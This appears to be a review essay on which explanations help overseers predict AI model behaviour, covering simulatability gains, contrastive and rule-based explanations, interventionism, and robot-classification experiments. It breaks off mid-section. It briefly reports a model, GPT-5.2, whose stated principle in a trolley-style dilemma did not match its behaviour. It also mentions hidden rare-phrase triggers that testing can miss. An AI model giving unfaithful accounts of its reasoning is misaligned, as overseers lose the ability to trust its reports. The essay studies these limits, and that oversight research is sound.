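# Which kinds of explanation help people predict what an AI model will do on new inputs

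## What is being explained, and what counts as a successful prediction

An explanation of an AI model's decision is an account of why the model gave a particular output for a particular input. It may be a sentence, an if-then rule, a set of scores or a formula. A person can write it, an algorithm can compute it by probing the model, or a language model can generate one for its own output. People want explanations for many reasons, including fairness, debugging and legal accountability. They also want them for prediction, because someone who understands why a model gave one output should be better able to predict what it will do on a new input. Whether explanations help with prediction, and which kinds do, has to be tested empirically.

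Predicting a model's behaviour on new inputs matters most to overseers, the people, or AI systems acting for them, who must judge how a model will behave and whether to allow it. Test results help with that judgement but cannot settle it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) pointed out in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that testing is almost never complete, because nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system might fail.

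The safety reviews in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, are a current example. The company separates research on a model, use by its own staff, and release to outsiders. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Release abruptly widens the range of users, tasks and environments, so the reviewers' decision rests on a forecast of how the model will behave in conditions that their tests can only sample.

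### One refusal, explained four ways

Take a model small enough to write down. It approves a loan when the applicant's income minus half of their debt is at least 20, with all amounts in thousands. An applicant with income 30 and debt 30 scores 15, and the model refuses. Here are four explanations of that refusal, all of them true:

- A causal statement names a feature as the reason for this one decision: the model refused because of high debt.
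- A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have changed the output: with a debt of 20, the model would have approved.
- A rule-based explanation is an if-then statement covering a class of inputs: if debt is above 25, the model refuses. This holds for all neighbouring applicants with incomes up to 32.
- The formula itself: income minus half of debt, compared with 20.

Now suppose that someone has read just one of these and must forecast the decision on a new applicant.

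| New applicant | Score and decision | Causal statement | Counterfactual | Rule | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income 31, debt 28 | 17, refuses | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Income 30, debt 22 | 19, refuses | unclear | refuse | no forecast | refuse |
| Income 20, debt 10 | 15, refuses | approve (wrong) | approve (wrong) | no forecast | refuse |
| Income 60, debt 30 | 45, approves | refuse (wrong) | refuse (wrong) | refuse (wrong) | approve |

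For the applicant with income 31 and debt 28, all four explanations lead to the right forecast. A study that tested only such similar applicants would find no difference between them. At income 30 and debt 22, the causal statement is hard to apply because the reader does not know how much debt counts as high. The counterfactual helps if the reader takes its figure of 20 as the threshold, which is correct at this income. At income 60 and debt 30, only the formula leads to the right forecast. The causal statement, the counterfactual and the rule all omit income, which was the same or nearly the same in every case they were built to cover.

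The counterfactual is one kind of contrastive explanation, a type that explains why the model gave this output rather than another. "The model approved someone with the same income and a debt of 18" is also contrastive, but it doesn't involve changing the applicant's own figures.

A feature attribution is a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Suppose the bank's average applicant has income 40 and debt 20, and so scores 30. The refused applicant scores 15 less, and an attribution would assign 10 of that shortfall to income and 5 to debt. This gives income the larger share, whereas the causal statement attributed the refusal to debt. Both can be correct because the attribution compares the applicant with the average applicant, while the causal statement depends on a different comparison, which it leaves unstated. A self-explanation is a language model's own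 account of its answer, written as reasoning before the answer or as a justification after it, and it can take any of these forms.

The formula does best in the table by construction, since the example started from it and it is the entire model, so the table doesn't show that overseers should just ask for the formula. For a large neural network, the equivalent is billions of numbers, and any explanation short enough to read leaves out nearly all of them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that explanations in general only approximate a model's reasoning and so lose information, which means an explanation won't match the model on some inputs.

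It is then useful to ask where the explanation and the model disagree, and whether the reader knows where. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare simplified explanations of AI models to Newtonian physics, which engineers rely on every day but which fails at very large and very small scales. They describe a trade-off among an approximation's simplicity, its accuracy, and the size of the domain it covers. The loan rule is simple and, for incomes up to 32, perfectly accurate. Adding a separate debt limit for each income band would extend it to all incomes and keep it roughly accurate, but each added limit would make it harder to read.

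An easier repair is to add the range to the rule: if debt is above 25 and income is at most 32, the model refuses. This version gives no prediction for the applicant with income 60, whereas the original gave a wrong one. That is an improvement for an overseer, because a known gap can prompt a test or a second opinion. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly argue that people can trust an approximation only if they know where it is reliable, where it fails and where its behaviour is uncertain.

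### Measuring whether an explanation helps

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. Simulatability is thus how well a predictor can forecast the outputs of a target model. The target model is the one being explained, and the predictor is the person or language model making the forecast.

Two tests are standard. In forward simulation, the predictor forecasts the target model's output on a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor knows the target model's output on one input and forecasts its output on an altered version. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed both tests, but in their counterfactual task participants had to find a change that would produce a desired output. Hase and Bansal instead showed participants the change and asked them to predict the result, because this is easier to run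 on a large scale. Despite its name, counterfactual simulation can test any kind of explanation, including rules and attributions, not only counterfactual explanations.

A raw score on either test means little by itself. If the bank's model refuses 70 of every 100 applicants, a predictor who always answers "refuse" is right 70% of the time without reading anything. Predictors also bring prior knowledge, such as the expectation that lenders dislike debt, and language models bring a great deal of it. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language-model predictors a description of a classification task and the names of the classes, but no explanations or examples of the target model's behaviour. The predictors still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The researchers chose test cases so that the target model was wrong on half of them, so always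 giving the correct answer would have scored 0.5. To reach 0.7, a predictor had to reproduce at least 40% of the target model's mistakes.

To isolate the explanation's effect, researchers measure accuracy with and without it, keeping everything else the same. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) show the predictor a question, the target model's answer and a new question, then show the same material with the explanation added. Both conditions must include the answer because it helps with prediction even without an explanation. For example, knowing that the model refused someone with income 30 and debt 30 helps predict its decision for someone with income 31 and debt 28. For this reason, Hase and Bansal compared examples with explanations to the same examples without them.

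The difference between the two scores is the simulatability gain:

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.78, the gain is 0.08. The same gain is more impressive when there was less room for improvement, and so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide it by the largest gain that was possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

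For the rise from 0.70 to 0.78, the normalized gain is 0.08 / 0.30, or about 0.27, so the explanation removed roughly a quarter of the errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.98 is also a gain of 0.08, but its normalized gain is 0.80. A negative value means that the explanation made forecasts worse. The normalized gain becomes unstable when the baseline is high. With 100 test cases, one more correct forecast changes it by 0.20 when the baseline is 0.95, compared with about 0.03 when the baseline is 0.70.

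Both figures are averages, so they can hide forecasts that the explanation made worse. A gain of 0.08 over 100 cases could mean that the explanation corrected 8 forecasts and spoiled none, or that it corrected 20 and spoiled 12. An overseer would want to know which, and Hong and Roth report the improved and worsened cases separately. Rare behaviour is a harder problem. If a model reveals private data in one conversation out of a thousand, a predictor who always forecasts that it won't is right 99.9% of the time but misses the only case of interest. An explanation that let the predictor foresee that case would raise accuracy by only 0.001, and a study with a few hundred test items would probably not include such a case.

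When an explanation concerns the same input the predictor is tested on, it can also raise accuracy just by giving the answer away, as "because of high debt" does for a loan decision. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) check whether a predictor can guess the output from the explanation alone. They compute the gain in accuracy separately for cases where it can and cases where it can't, then average the two with equal weight. Suppose explanations give the answer away in 80 of 100 cases and raise accuracy there by 0.30, but leave it unchanged in the other 20. The plain gain is 0.24 and the adjusted gain is 0.15. Most studies avoid this problem more simply, by explaining one set of inputs and testing on another.

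Studies differ in how they score an explanation that yields no forecast. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) class an altered input as unsimulatable if the explanation does not imply any output for it, and they compute precision only on the rest. Hase and Bansal require an answer on every input, because otherwise very narrow explanations would look too good. This choice can decide the outcome of a study. Suppose the loan rule, with its range written in, covers 10 of 100 test applicants and is right about all of them. Its precision is 1.0. If the predictor must answer every time and is right on 70% of cases without help, the rule raises accuracy only from 0.70 to 0.73. Precision is the better guide to whether an overseer can rely on the rule when it applies, and accuracy on all inputs is the better guide to how much the rule improves prediction overall.

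### Three meanings of "causal"

Researchers use the word "causal" for quite different things, so the claim that causal explanations help people predict what a model will do is hard to assess without a definition.

In psychology experiments, "causal" often describes a sentence with "because" in it. "The model refused because of high debt" is causal in this sense, and a person can write such a sentence without examining the model. It fits many different models. One might refuse everybody with a debt above 25, another might refuse whenever debt is at least as large as income, and a third might use the formula above. All three refuse the applicant with income 30 and debt 30, and "because of high debt" is a fair description of each. Their outputs differ for the applicant with income 60 and debt 30, so the sentence is little help in predicting what a model will do there.

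An if-then rule can be true even when its condition has no effect on the outcome, though some writers also call such rules causal because they tie a condition to an outcome. Suppose a bank's model refuses applicants with heavy debts for their incomes, and all the applicants from one postcode happen to have such debts. The rule "If the applicant lives in that postcode, the model refuses" then fits every case in the bank's files, but moving an applicant across town would not change the decision, because the model does not use the address.

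In the most demanding sense, an explanation is an account of the causal mechanism that produces the output, supported by interventions on the model. In the loan case, an investigator could hold income at 30 and lower the debt step by step until the decision flips, at 20. At income 40 it flips at a debt of 40, and at income 50 at a debt of 60. Each extra unit of income raises the debt threshold by two units, and knowing this brings the investigator close to recovering the formula. Doshi-Velez and Kim use "causality" in nearly this way, to mean that the change in output predicted from a perturbation will occur in the real system.

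However, interventions on inputs support the account only over the range the investigator tried. If the model also refused anyone with a debt above 200, experiments with smaller debts would not reveal it. In a neural network, the investigator can also change quantities inside the model and observe the effect on the output. Hong and Roth list accounts of a model's internal circuits or representations as a separate type of explanation from attributions and from the text that models write about themselves. It is clearest to use "causal statement" only for the sentence with "because", "rule" for a rule, and "mechanism" only for accounts supported by interventions.

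### How new is the new input?

"New" can also mean many things. The easiest case is another input of the same kind, such as another applicant from the same bank's customers, who might have income 45 and debt 18. The predictor hasn't seen this applicant before but has seen many similar ones.

A small edit changes a little of an input whose output the predictor already knows. Mayne and colleagues allow at most two features to differ, because more distant inputs begin to test what else the predictor knows about the model. They illustrate this with an example from Chen and colleagues, in which a model's explanation says that a hummingbird, at two grams, is heavier than a pea, at one gram. The altered question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the predictor needs the weight the model would assign to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include.

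Counting changed features is a rough measure of closeness, though. The applicant with income 60 and debt 30 differs from the refused applicant in one feature, and the applicant with income 31 and debt 28 differs in two. The first applicant, on whom three of the four explanations fail, is therefore nearer by this count. Mayne and colleagues sort numerical features into bands before counting, which removes trivial differences but still treats a jump across several bands as a single change.

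An out-of-distribution input is unlike those used to train the model or those used to build its explanations. An input can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. A customer with income 60 and debt 30 may be ordinary for the bank, with thousands like them in the training data, and still lie well outside the neighbourhood that the rule describes. A shipping company applying for the same loan, with debts of 40 million, might be unlike anything the model has processed. Even a good account of how the model treats households may be worthless for that company, because a learned model can behave in ways that ordinary cases never reveal. Good forecasts at income 31 and debt 28 are weak evidence about the customer with income 60 and weaker still about the shipping company. Most published tests use new inputs of the same kind or small edits, but an overseer approving a release also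 has to consider inputs as unusual as the shipping company.

### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that produced the output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. People easily confuse the two. Suppose a model that never receives employment histories refuses a loan. Many loan officers would accept the explanation that it refused because the applicant has changed jobs twice this year, but that explanation would be false. A full list of a neural network's weights is as faithful as an explanation can be, but human readers would not find it convincing.

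Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, explaining that when the numbers were equal it would follow a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve. The stated principle is reasonable and easy to understand, but anyone who relied on it would have wrongly predicted that the model would go straight on again.

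Mayne and colleagues come close to saying that an explanation which improves forecasts must be faithful. They work from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, and they use the normalized gain as a measure of faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), an earlier paper by Hong and Roth, likewise describes simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model.

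Jacovi and Goldberg caution that an explanation can help users even when it has nothing to do with how the system reached its output. They imagine a system that explains its output by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and they do better at their task. That task is to judge whether the output is right rather than to forecast it, but the same thing can happen with forecasts. The postcode rule would produce a sizeable simulatability gain on the bank's existing customers while being wrong about what drives the decision.

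The strength of a gain as evidence of faithfulness therefore depends on which inputs were used to measure it. Testing on new applicants from the same pool can't reveal the postcode rule, because postcode and debt are correlated among them. Changing an applicant's postcode while keeping their finances the same reveals it immediately. An overseer who only needs forecasts about similar customers could accept the postcode rule, but it would be inadequate for deciding whether the bank may use the model in another city, where there is no reason to expect the same postcode pattern.

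## What philosophers say an explanation tells us about new cases

Someone could use postcodes to predict a bank model's refusals correctly for years without knowing why the model refused anyone. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about whether it is possible to predict accurately in this way without being able to explain. Their theories also have different implications for which explanations will help people predict new cases.

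### Explanation as prediction after the fact

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) argue in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* that a sound explanation is an argument whose premises are general laws and the particular conditions that held beforehand, and whose conclusion describes the event. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, the laws must be needed to derive it, and the premises must be testable and true. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model. For example, when a thermometer is plunged into hot water, its mercury drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms and expands first, which makes room for the mercury to sink. Then the mercury warms, and it expands more than glass does. Anyone who knew these laws and conditions in advance could have predicted both the drop and the rise.

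Hempel and Oppenheim generalize the point in their symmetry thesis, which holds that the same argument is an explanation if given after the event and a prediction if given before. An explanation that could not have served as a prediction is therefore incomplete. They apply this test to the everyday statement that a car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed. Nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone, because the statement includes no law and leaves out most of the relevant conditions. Sometimes a listener can supply what is missing. Someone told that sugar disappeared because it was put in hot tea, for example, can add that sugar dissolves in hot liquid. If Hempel and Oppenheim are right, a bare causal statement about an AI model helps people predict what it will do only when they already have a suitable general belief to add, and that belief may well be about people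 or banks rather than about the model.

The best-known counterexamples to the symmetry thesis are predictions that explain nothing. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because falling air pressure causes both. Anyone can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Anyone can also predict that a man who takes birth control pills won't become pregnant, but the pills don't explain why he doesn't. Woodward and Hitchcock (2003) observe in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I* that few philosophers still accepted the deductive-nomological model in its original form.

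The half of the thesis that matters more to an overseer is that a full explanation would have supported a prediction. These cases don't challenge that half, but chance events do. The philosopher David Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that people can explain a chance event, even an improbable one, by describing what led up to it, but can't explain why it happened rather than the alternative, because the same things would have led up to the alternative. This applies to language models that choose their words partly at random. When the same prompt sometimes yields a refusal and sometimes an answer, an explanation can at most support a forecast of how often each will occur.

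### What a contrast holds fixed

Lewis doesn't require an explanation to be a complete argument. In his theory, to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, and people can have more or less of that information. The causal history of a car crash, for example, can include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, along with the causes of each. Someone who asks a contrastive question is requesting one part of the history. If asked why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford or Uppsala, Lewis can answer that Monash University invited him. He also likes places where he has good friends, but that would have been part of the history of a trip to Oxford too, so it doesn't answer the question.

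Lewis's test is whether the cited cause would also have been a cause of the alternative, which philosophers call the foil. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton shows that this test is too easy to pass. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis as well. The Monash invitation would still have been a cause of going to Monash and not of going to Oxford, but it would no longer explain the choice. Lipton instead proposes a difference condition, which requires the explanation to cite a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. If Smith developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones did not, then Smith's syphilis explains the contrast only if Jones never had syphilis. The condition mirrors John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one. Lipton admits that the condition needs more work, for instance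 where the two cases differ in several ways.

Lipton compares Smith with Jones because the question "What would have been different if Smith had stayed healthy?" is far too vague. Choosing Jones as the foil holds fixed everything the two men have in common, including similarities that the questioner doesn't know about. Given that shared background, the cited difference is enough to produce the outcome, and nobody has to list the background. Lipton calls this "sufficiency on the cheap". It is useful for repairs. A complete account of why a car is belching black smoke would include many things that the engine also needs in order to run, whereas an explanation of why it is smoking rather than running normally points to the fault.

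A contrastive explanation leaves out the background that the two cases share, which limits its use for prediction, because the difference it cites is sufficient only where that background stays the same. For example, Smith developed paresis and Jones did not because only Smith had syphilis. But most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so someone who knows this explanation should still predict that a third person with syphilis will not develop it.

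For a model that sorts inputs into two classes, the limit has a geometrical form. The inputs at which the decision flips make up the model's decision boundary. A counterfactual explanation that gives the smallest sufficient change to one feature locates a single point on it. Suppose the boundary is straight, so that with *d* features it satisfies

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d = b

Multiplying every weight and *b* by the same nonzero number leaves the boundary where it was, so there are *d* unknowns, and a reader needs *d* suitably spread boundary points to work them out. Two counterfactuals would be enough in the loan example, while a straight boundary in 20 features needs 20. No number is enough for a curved boundary unless the reader also knows something about its shape. A reader with one counterfactual can predict the decision for inputs on the line between the original and the altered case,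 provided the decision flips only once along it. For other inputs, the reader has to guess the boundary's direction.

### Rules and the cases they cover

General rules seem better suited to new cases, and Philip Kitcher's theory of explanation, developed in the 1980s, provides a philosophical argument for them. Kitcher held that science improves understanding by using the same few patterns of argument to derive many facts, which leaves fewer facts that people must simply accept. On this view, the best explanation of a model's refusal is the pattern that also accounts for thousands of its other decisions. Someone who has learned the pattern can apply it to the next case without a new explanation.

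Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, object that Kitcher counts the wrong thing. A generalization can have wide scope, meaning that it covers many cases, without giving any information about what would happen if something changed. For example, the microwave radiation left over from the big bang has a temperature of about 3 degrees above absolute zero in every region of the universe. That generalization has enormous scope, but it doesn't include anything a person could change, even in principle, to get a different temperature. Hitchcock and Woodward also imagine one neural circuit found in both snails and humans and another found in only one species of snail. Generalizations about the first circuit cover far more animals, but they may hold up no better than generalizations about the second when an experimenter alters the circuit.

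Their other objection is that Kitcher's theory rules out explanations that are shallow but genuine. Kitcher denies that a flagpole's shadow explains its height, on the ground that explaining heights by shadows belongs to a less unified body of explanations than the alternative. By that standard, Galileo's law of falling bodies explains nothing either, because Newton's laws are more unified. Any rule about a neural network that is short enough to read is shallow in the same way as Galileo's law, so a theory that rejects all shallow explanations is of little use here.

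Scope still matters for forecasting. A rule gives a forecast for every input that meets its condition and for no others. If new inputs come from the same source as the old ones, a rule with wide scope and a good record will probably keep working. The barometer is a good instrument for the same reason. But wide scope alone doesn't ensure that a rule will keep working once somebody changes the inputs or they start to come from a different source.

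### Interventions and invariance

Woodward's interventionism is the theory that deals most directly with change. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), Woodward proposes that explanatory relationships are those that people could in principle use for manipulation and control. The test is whether the relationship would continue to hold if someone intervened on one of its variables. To find out whether X affects Y, the investigator needs a way of changing X that meets four conditions:

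- It changes the value of X, and nothing else is responsible for that change.
- The change in X is one that should alter Y, if the proposed relationship is correct.
- It affects Y, if at all, only through X.
- It does not correlate with other causes of Y, apart from those that lie on the path through X.

A drug trial can mislead if patients find out that they are receiving the drug and hope alone helps them recover, because the treatment then affects recovery other than through the drug itself. It can also mislead if the treated patients were healthier to begin with, because treatment then correlates with another cause of recovery. Woodward describes a proper intervention on a barometer, in which a random number generator picks a high or low reading and someone moves the dial there and nails it in place. Storms occur or not regardless of where the dial is set, so the dial no longer correlates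 with them, which is why the reading never explained the storm.

"If the barometer were falling, there would be a storm" is true when the weather moves the dial and false when a person does. Woodward calls a claim about what would happen if someone moved the dial an active counterfactual, and holds that explanation requires relationships that support active counterfactuals. In machine learning, p(y | x) is the probability of y when someone observes x, and p(y | do(x)) is its probability when someone sets x. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with an example in which the season affects both rain and the use of a lawn sprinkler.

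Some invented numbers show how large the gap can be. Suppose half the days fall in a wet season, with rain on 70% of them and the sprinkler off on 90%. The other half fall in a dry season, with rain on 10% of days and the sprinkler off on 10%. The pavement is slippery if it rains or the sprinkler runs. Then:

p(slippery | off) = 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64

p(slippery | do(off)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.40

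Someone who walks past a sprinkler and sees that it is off should expect a slippery pavement, because it is probably the wet season. A gardener who switches the sprinkler off on a randomly chosen day should not draw that conclusion, because switching it off gives no evidence about the season. An overseer is in the gardener's position when forecasting how a model will treat an input that someone has edited, perhaps to get around a safeguard.

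Woodward calls a relationship invariant if it continues to hold under at least some interventions on its own variables. Accidental truths can also hold while unrelated things change, so that isn't enough to make a relationship invariant. Woodward's example is "All the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes", which is unaffected by the position of Mars. It isn't invariant, because putting a penny in the pocket doesn't turn the penny into a dime.

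Above that threshold, invariance comes in degrees. Woodward uses an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who imagined measuring how a car's top speed on a flat, dry road depends on the position of the gas pedal. A driver could use the measured relationship to control the car, but the relationship would no longer hold on a hill, in a headwind, after a mechanic had cleaned the spark plugs, or if the driver stamped hard enough to break the pedal. The engineering principles behind the car hold through all of these changes and also explain the pedal measurements.

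For Hitchcock and Woodward this range of changes is what makes an explanation deep: one explanation is deeper than another if it answers more questions about what would happen if things were different. They give the example of a plant whose height depends on water and fertilizer:

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertilizer + error

This is a real explanation but a shallow one. It fails if a gardener pours the season's whole supply of water on the plant on the last day, a case that a theory of how plants grow would cover. A bare statement that one event caused another is shallower still, because it covers only what would have happened without the cause. For example, saying that the charge on a wire caused the electric field nearby means that the field would not have existed without that charge. Coulomb's law, by contrast, gives the field for every amount of charge.

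Hitchcock and Woodward list seven ways for one generalization to be more invariant than another. They suggest that the most fundamental is to turn a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law relates the height of a fall to its duration near the earth's surface. Newton's laws include the mass and radius of the planet, so they also give the duration on Mars. Writing "near the earth's surface" into Galileo's law would remove its exceptions without adding information about Mars. Similarly, adding a range to an if-then rule about an AI model would remove the rule's exceptions without adding information about what the model does outside that range.

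In *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018) argue that philosophers have used the name "stability" for two separate virtues, breadth and guidance. An overseer can use both breadth, meaning relationships that hold in many circumstances, and guidance, meaning some way of telling which circumstances those are.

If interventionism is right, an account of a model's mechanism should hold for new inputs within its range of invariance, even inputs that look nothing like the old ones. It may still not be the best predictor on familiar inputs. Hitchcock and Woodward point out that rough generalizations drawn straight from data are often more accurate for cases like those in the data than deeper theories, which idealize. A rule might therefore predict better than a mechanism in a study that uses ordinary inputs, but worse if the same study used unusual ones.

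### Explanations that agree on every case so far

All of this assumes that somebody has found the right relationship. Any finite set of cases fits many relationships that disagree elsewhere, a problem that philosophers call underdetermination. Hitchcock and Woodward construct an example from Galileo's law, h = 4.9t², with height in metres and time in seconds. Suppose that the only observed falls were from 10 and 20 metres. The equation

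h + (h − 10)(h − 20) = 4.9t²

fits both perfectly, because the added term is zero at each of these heights. For a fall from 30 metres Galileo's law gives 2.5 seconds and this equation gives 6.9. For 15 metres the equation has no solution at all.

The number of such rivals grows quickly. A model that answers yes or no from ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 possible inputs. Suppose an overseer has seen its output on 1,000 of them. There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to fill in the remaining 24, and for any one of these inputs exactly half of the ways give "yes", so the observed outputs alone don't favour either answer. An explanation that fits all 1,000 cases is only one of these 16.8 million candidates, and any reason to prefer it has to come from elsewhere, such as its simplicity or what people know about how the model works.

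Kitcher's theory favours the candidate that covers the cases with the fewest patterns, which would rule out the contrived equation. This is sensible, but it assumes that the model is simple in the same respects as the explanation. Hitchcock and Woodward rule out the equation by requiring that a relationship hold throughout some neighbourhood of the actual values, not only at scattered points. This works for a fall from 10.5 metres, but it doesn't settle what happens far from those values. Galileo's law and Newton's agree closely for any drop from a building but diverge for a drop from a height comparable to the earth's radius.

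Interventions rule out some rival accounts that observation can't, such as the postcode rule. But investigators can only intervene on features that somebody has thought of. If a model behaves differently whenever a certain rare phrase appears in the input, an account built only from inputs without the phrase can pass every test and still fail on inputs that contain it. Investigators who study a neural network from the inside might find the part that responds to the phrase, but they too would have to extrapolate from the internal states they had tried. Underdetermination therefore affects mechanisms as well as rules and contrasts, though a mechanism offers more kinds of evidence for choosing among the candidates.

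### What people ask for and what they need

The case for contrastive explanations in AI comes mainly from research on people. In a 2019 review of work in philosophy and the social sciences, the computer scientist Tim Miller argued that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else, and that explanations of AI should be contrastive too. Mittelstadt and colleagues also argue that why-questions call for explanations that are contrastive, select a few causes and leave room for dialogue, whereas most work in explainable AI produces simplified approximations of a complex model's decision-making. They argue that most available methods are, at best, reliable for one part of a model's behaviour but misleading about the whole. They also cite a finding by Miller and others that no paper on a curated reading list for the field used social-science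 research on explanation.

Philosophers disagree about whether contrasts are as basic as this suggests. Gijsbers (2018) leaves open, for any theory, whether the thing to be explained is a contrast. David-Hillel Ruben objects that appealing to contrasts adds nothing to ordinary causal theories. On this view, "Why Smith rather than Jones?" concerns two facts, that Smith has paresis and that Jones doesn't, and a causal theory can already explain each of them.

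Ruben's objection is persuasive as a claim about content, because the complete causal account already contains everything in the contrastive answer. Lewis, who uses contrasts freely, treats them as a way to indicate which information the questioner wants. Lipton's smoking car suggests why that selection matters, since an owner given a complete causal account of the smoke might still not know what to repair. The objection leaves open whether contrasts help people predict what a large model will do, because nobody can read the complete account of such a model and people need some way to select from it.

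Miller's evidence doesn't settle that question either. It covers which questions people ask and which answers they accept, but testing a claim about prediction requires scoring people's forecasts with and without the explanation. Part of the argument even suggests the opposite. Mittelstadt and colleagues report Miller's view that everyday explanations address why particular facts occurred rather than general relationships. But forecasting a new case requires knowing some general relationship. Mittelstadt and colleagues also describe simplified models as a "do it yourself kit" for explanations. Within the range where such a model is accurate, its user can work out what would happen for any change to an input and can find contrasts for any foil, but the user couldn't reconstruct the model from a single contrast.

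An example they take from Miller shows what gets lost. Someone identifies a creature with six legs and four wings as a bee. If told that it really has two wings, the person may decide it is a fly. If told that it has three, the person will probably conclude that it is a bee that has lost a wing. The person would take it for a spider only if told both that it has eight legs and that it has no wings. "It has four wings, not two" is an excellent answer to "Why a bee rather than a fly?", but it doesn't help with the three-winged creature or the spider.

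Lewis argues more bluntly against treating people's preferences as a standard for explanations. He points out that some people are satisfied only by explanations that reveal the sinister doings of the CIA. They should hear about the CIA if it was involved, but if it wasn't, telling them what they hoped to hear doesn't make the explanation any better.

Asking for contrastive explanations might still help people predict well, because they tend to choose the outcome they expected as the foil. An overseer who asks why a model refused a request rather than answering it probably expected an answer, and a good contrastive explanation identifies the feature that this expectation overlooked. The overseer may then predict better on similar requests. But this benefit depends on having seen the model do something surprising, and nobody has yet been surprised by its response to an untried input.

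## Psychology experiments on how explaining changes what people generalize

Psychologists have tested whether explaining things leads people to look for the general relationships they need to make predictions. Most of these experiments are not about AI. Participants learn about invented robots, plants or diseases, write or read an explanation, and then judge new examples. Using invented material limits the influence of what people already believe. That influence would be hard to limit with a loan model, because almost everyone has opinions about debt.

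### Looking for a rule that covers every case

People who explain material to themselves tend to learn more than people who read it twice or think aloud, and the advantage is greatest on problems that go beyond what they studied. In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, Williams and Lombrozo (2010) propose a reason based on theories like Kitcher's, which hold that explaining a fact means showing that it fits a general pattern. If that is right, people who try to explain will search for patterns and prefer those that cover more cases.

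To test this, Williams and Lombrozo invented two kinds of robot, glorps and drents, and showed participants four of each. A robot's colour did not indicate its kind. Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, a pattern the researchers call the 75% rule. All the glorps had pointy feet and all the drents had flat feet, which they call the 100% rule. This rule was harder to spot because each of the eight robots had differently shaped feet.

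In every experiment, one group explained why the robots might be glorps or drents, while a comparison group did a different task with the same robots for the same length of time. Both groups then classified new robots and said what distinguished the two kinds.

| What the comparison group did | Explainers who reported the 100% rule | Comparison group who reported it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Described each robot | 26 of 75 | 6 of 75 |
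| Thought aloud | 48 of 120 | 16 of 120 |
| Studied freely | 17 of 60 | 8 of 60 |

Across the three experiments, about 36% of explainers found the rule, compared with 12% of the others. Nearly two-thirds of the explainers still missed it, even though it covered all eight robots in front of them.

The new robots tested prediction because some had foot shapes that participants had not seen before, along with a body shape more typical of the other kind. In the experiment with descriptions, explainers classified more of these robots correctly by their feet, so at least some of them had learned "pointy" and "flat" rather than a list of shapes.

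People who described the robots mentioned feet more often than the explainers did, but they usually named the particular shape and missed what the shapes had in common, so greater attention to the feet doesn't explain the result. Similarly, a feature attribution with a high score for "feet" would direct a reader to the right part of the robot without indicating that pointiness matters. This suggests that attributions should improve forecasts mainly when readers can already guess how the highlighted feature affects the output. Researchers could test this by comparing the forecasts of readers who see a score for "feet" with those of readers who see the same score for "pointy feet".

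Noticing exceptions wasn't enough for people to find the 100% rule either. In Williams and Lombrozo's second experiment, 60 people thought aloud about the two robots that broke the 75% rule. Of the 25 with usable answers about whether they noticed the exceptions, 16 had. But only 8 of the 60 reported the 100% rule, compared with 26 of the 60 people who had to explain the same two robots.

### Overgeneralizing when there are exceptions

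A search for broad patterns can go wrong when the patterns are unreliable. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) had 240 people learn to sort ten vehicles into two classes, Dax and Kez. For each vehicle, participants read a description, guessed the class, saw the right answer, and then spent seven seconds either explaining that answer or thinking aloud. They went through all ten vehicles repeatedly until they completed a round without mistakes or had done 15 rounds.

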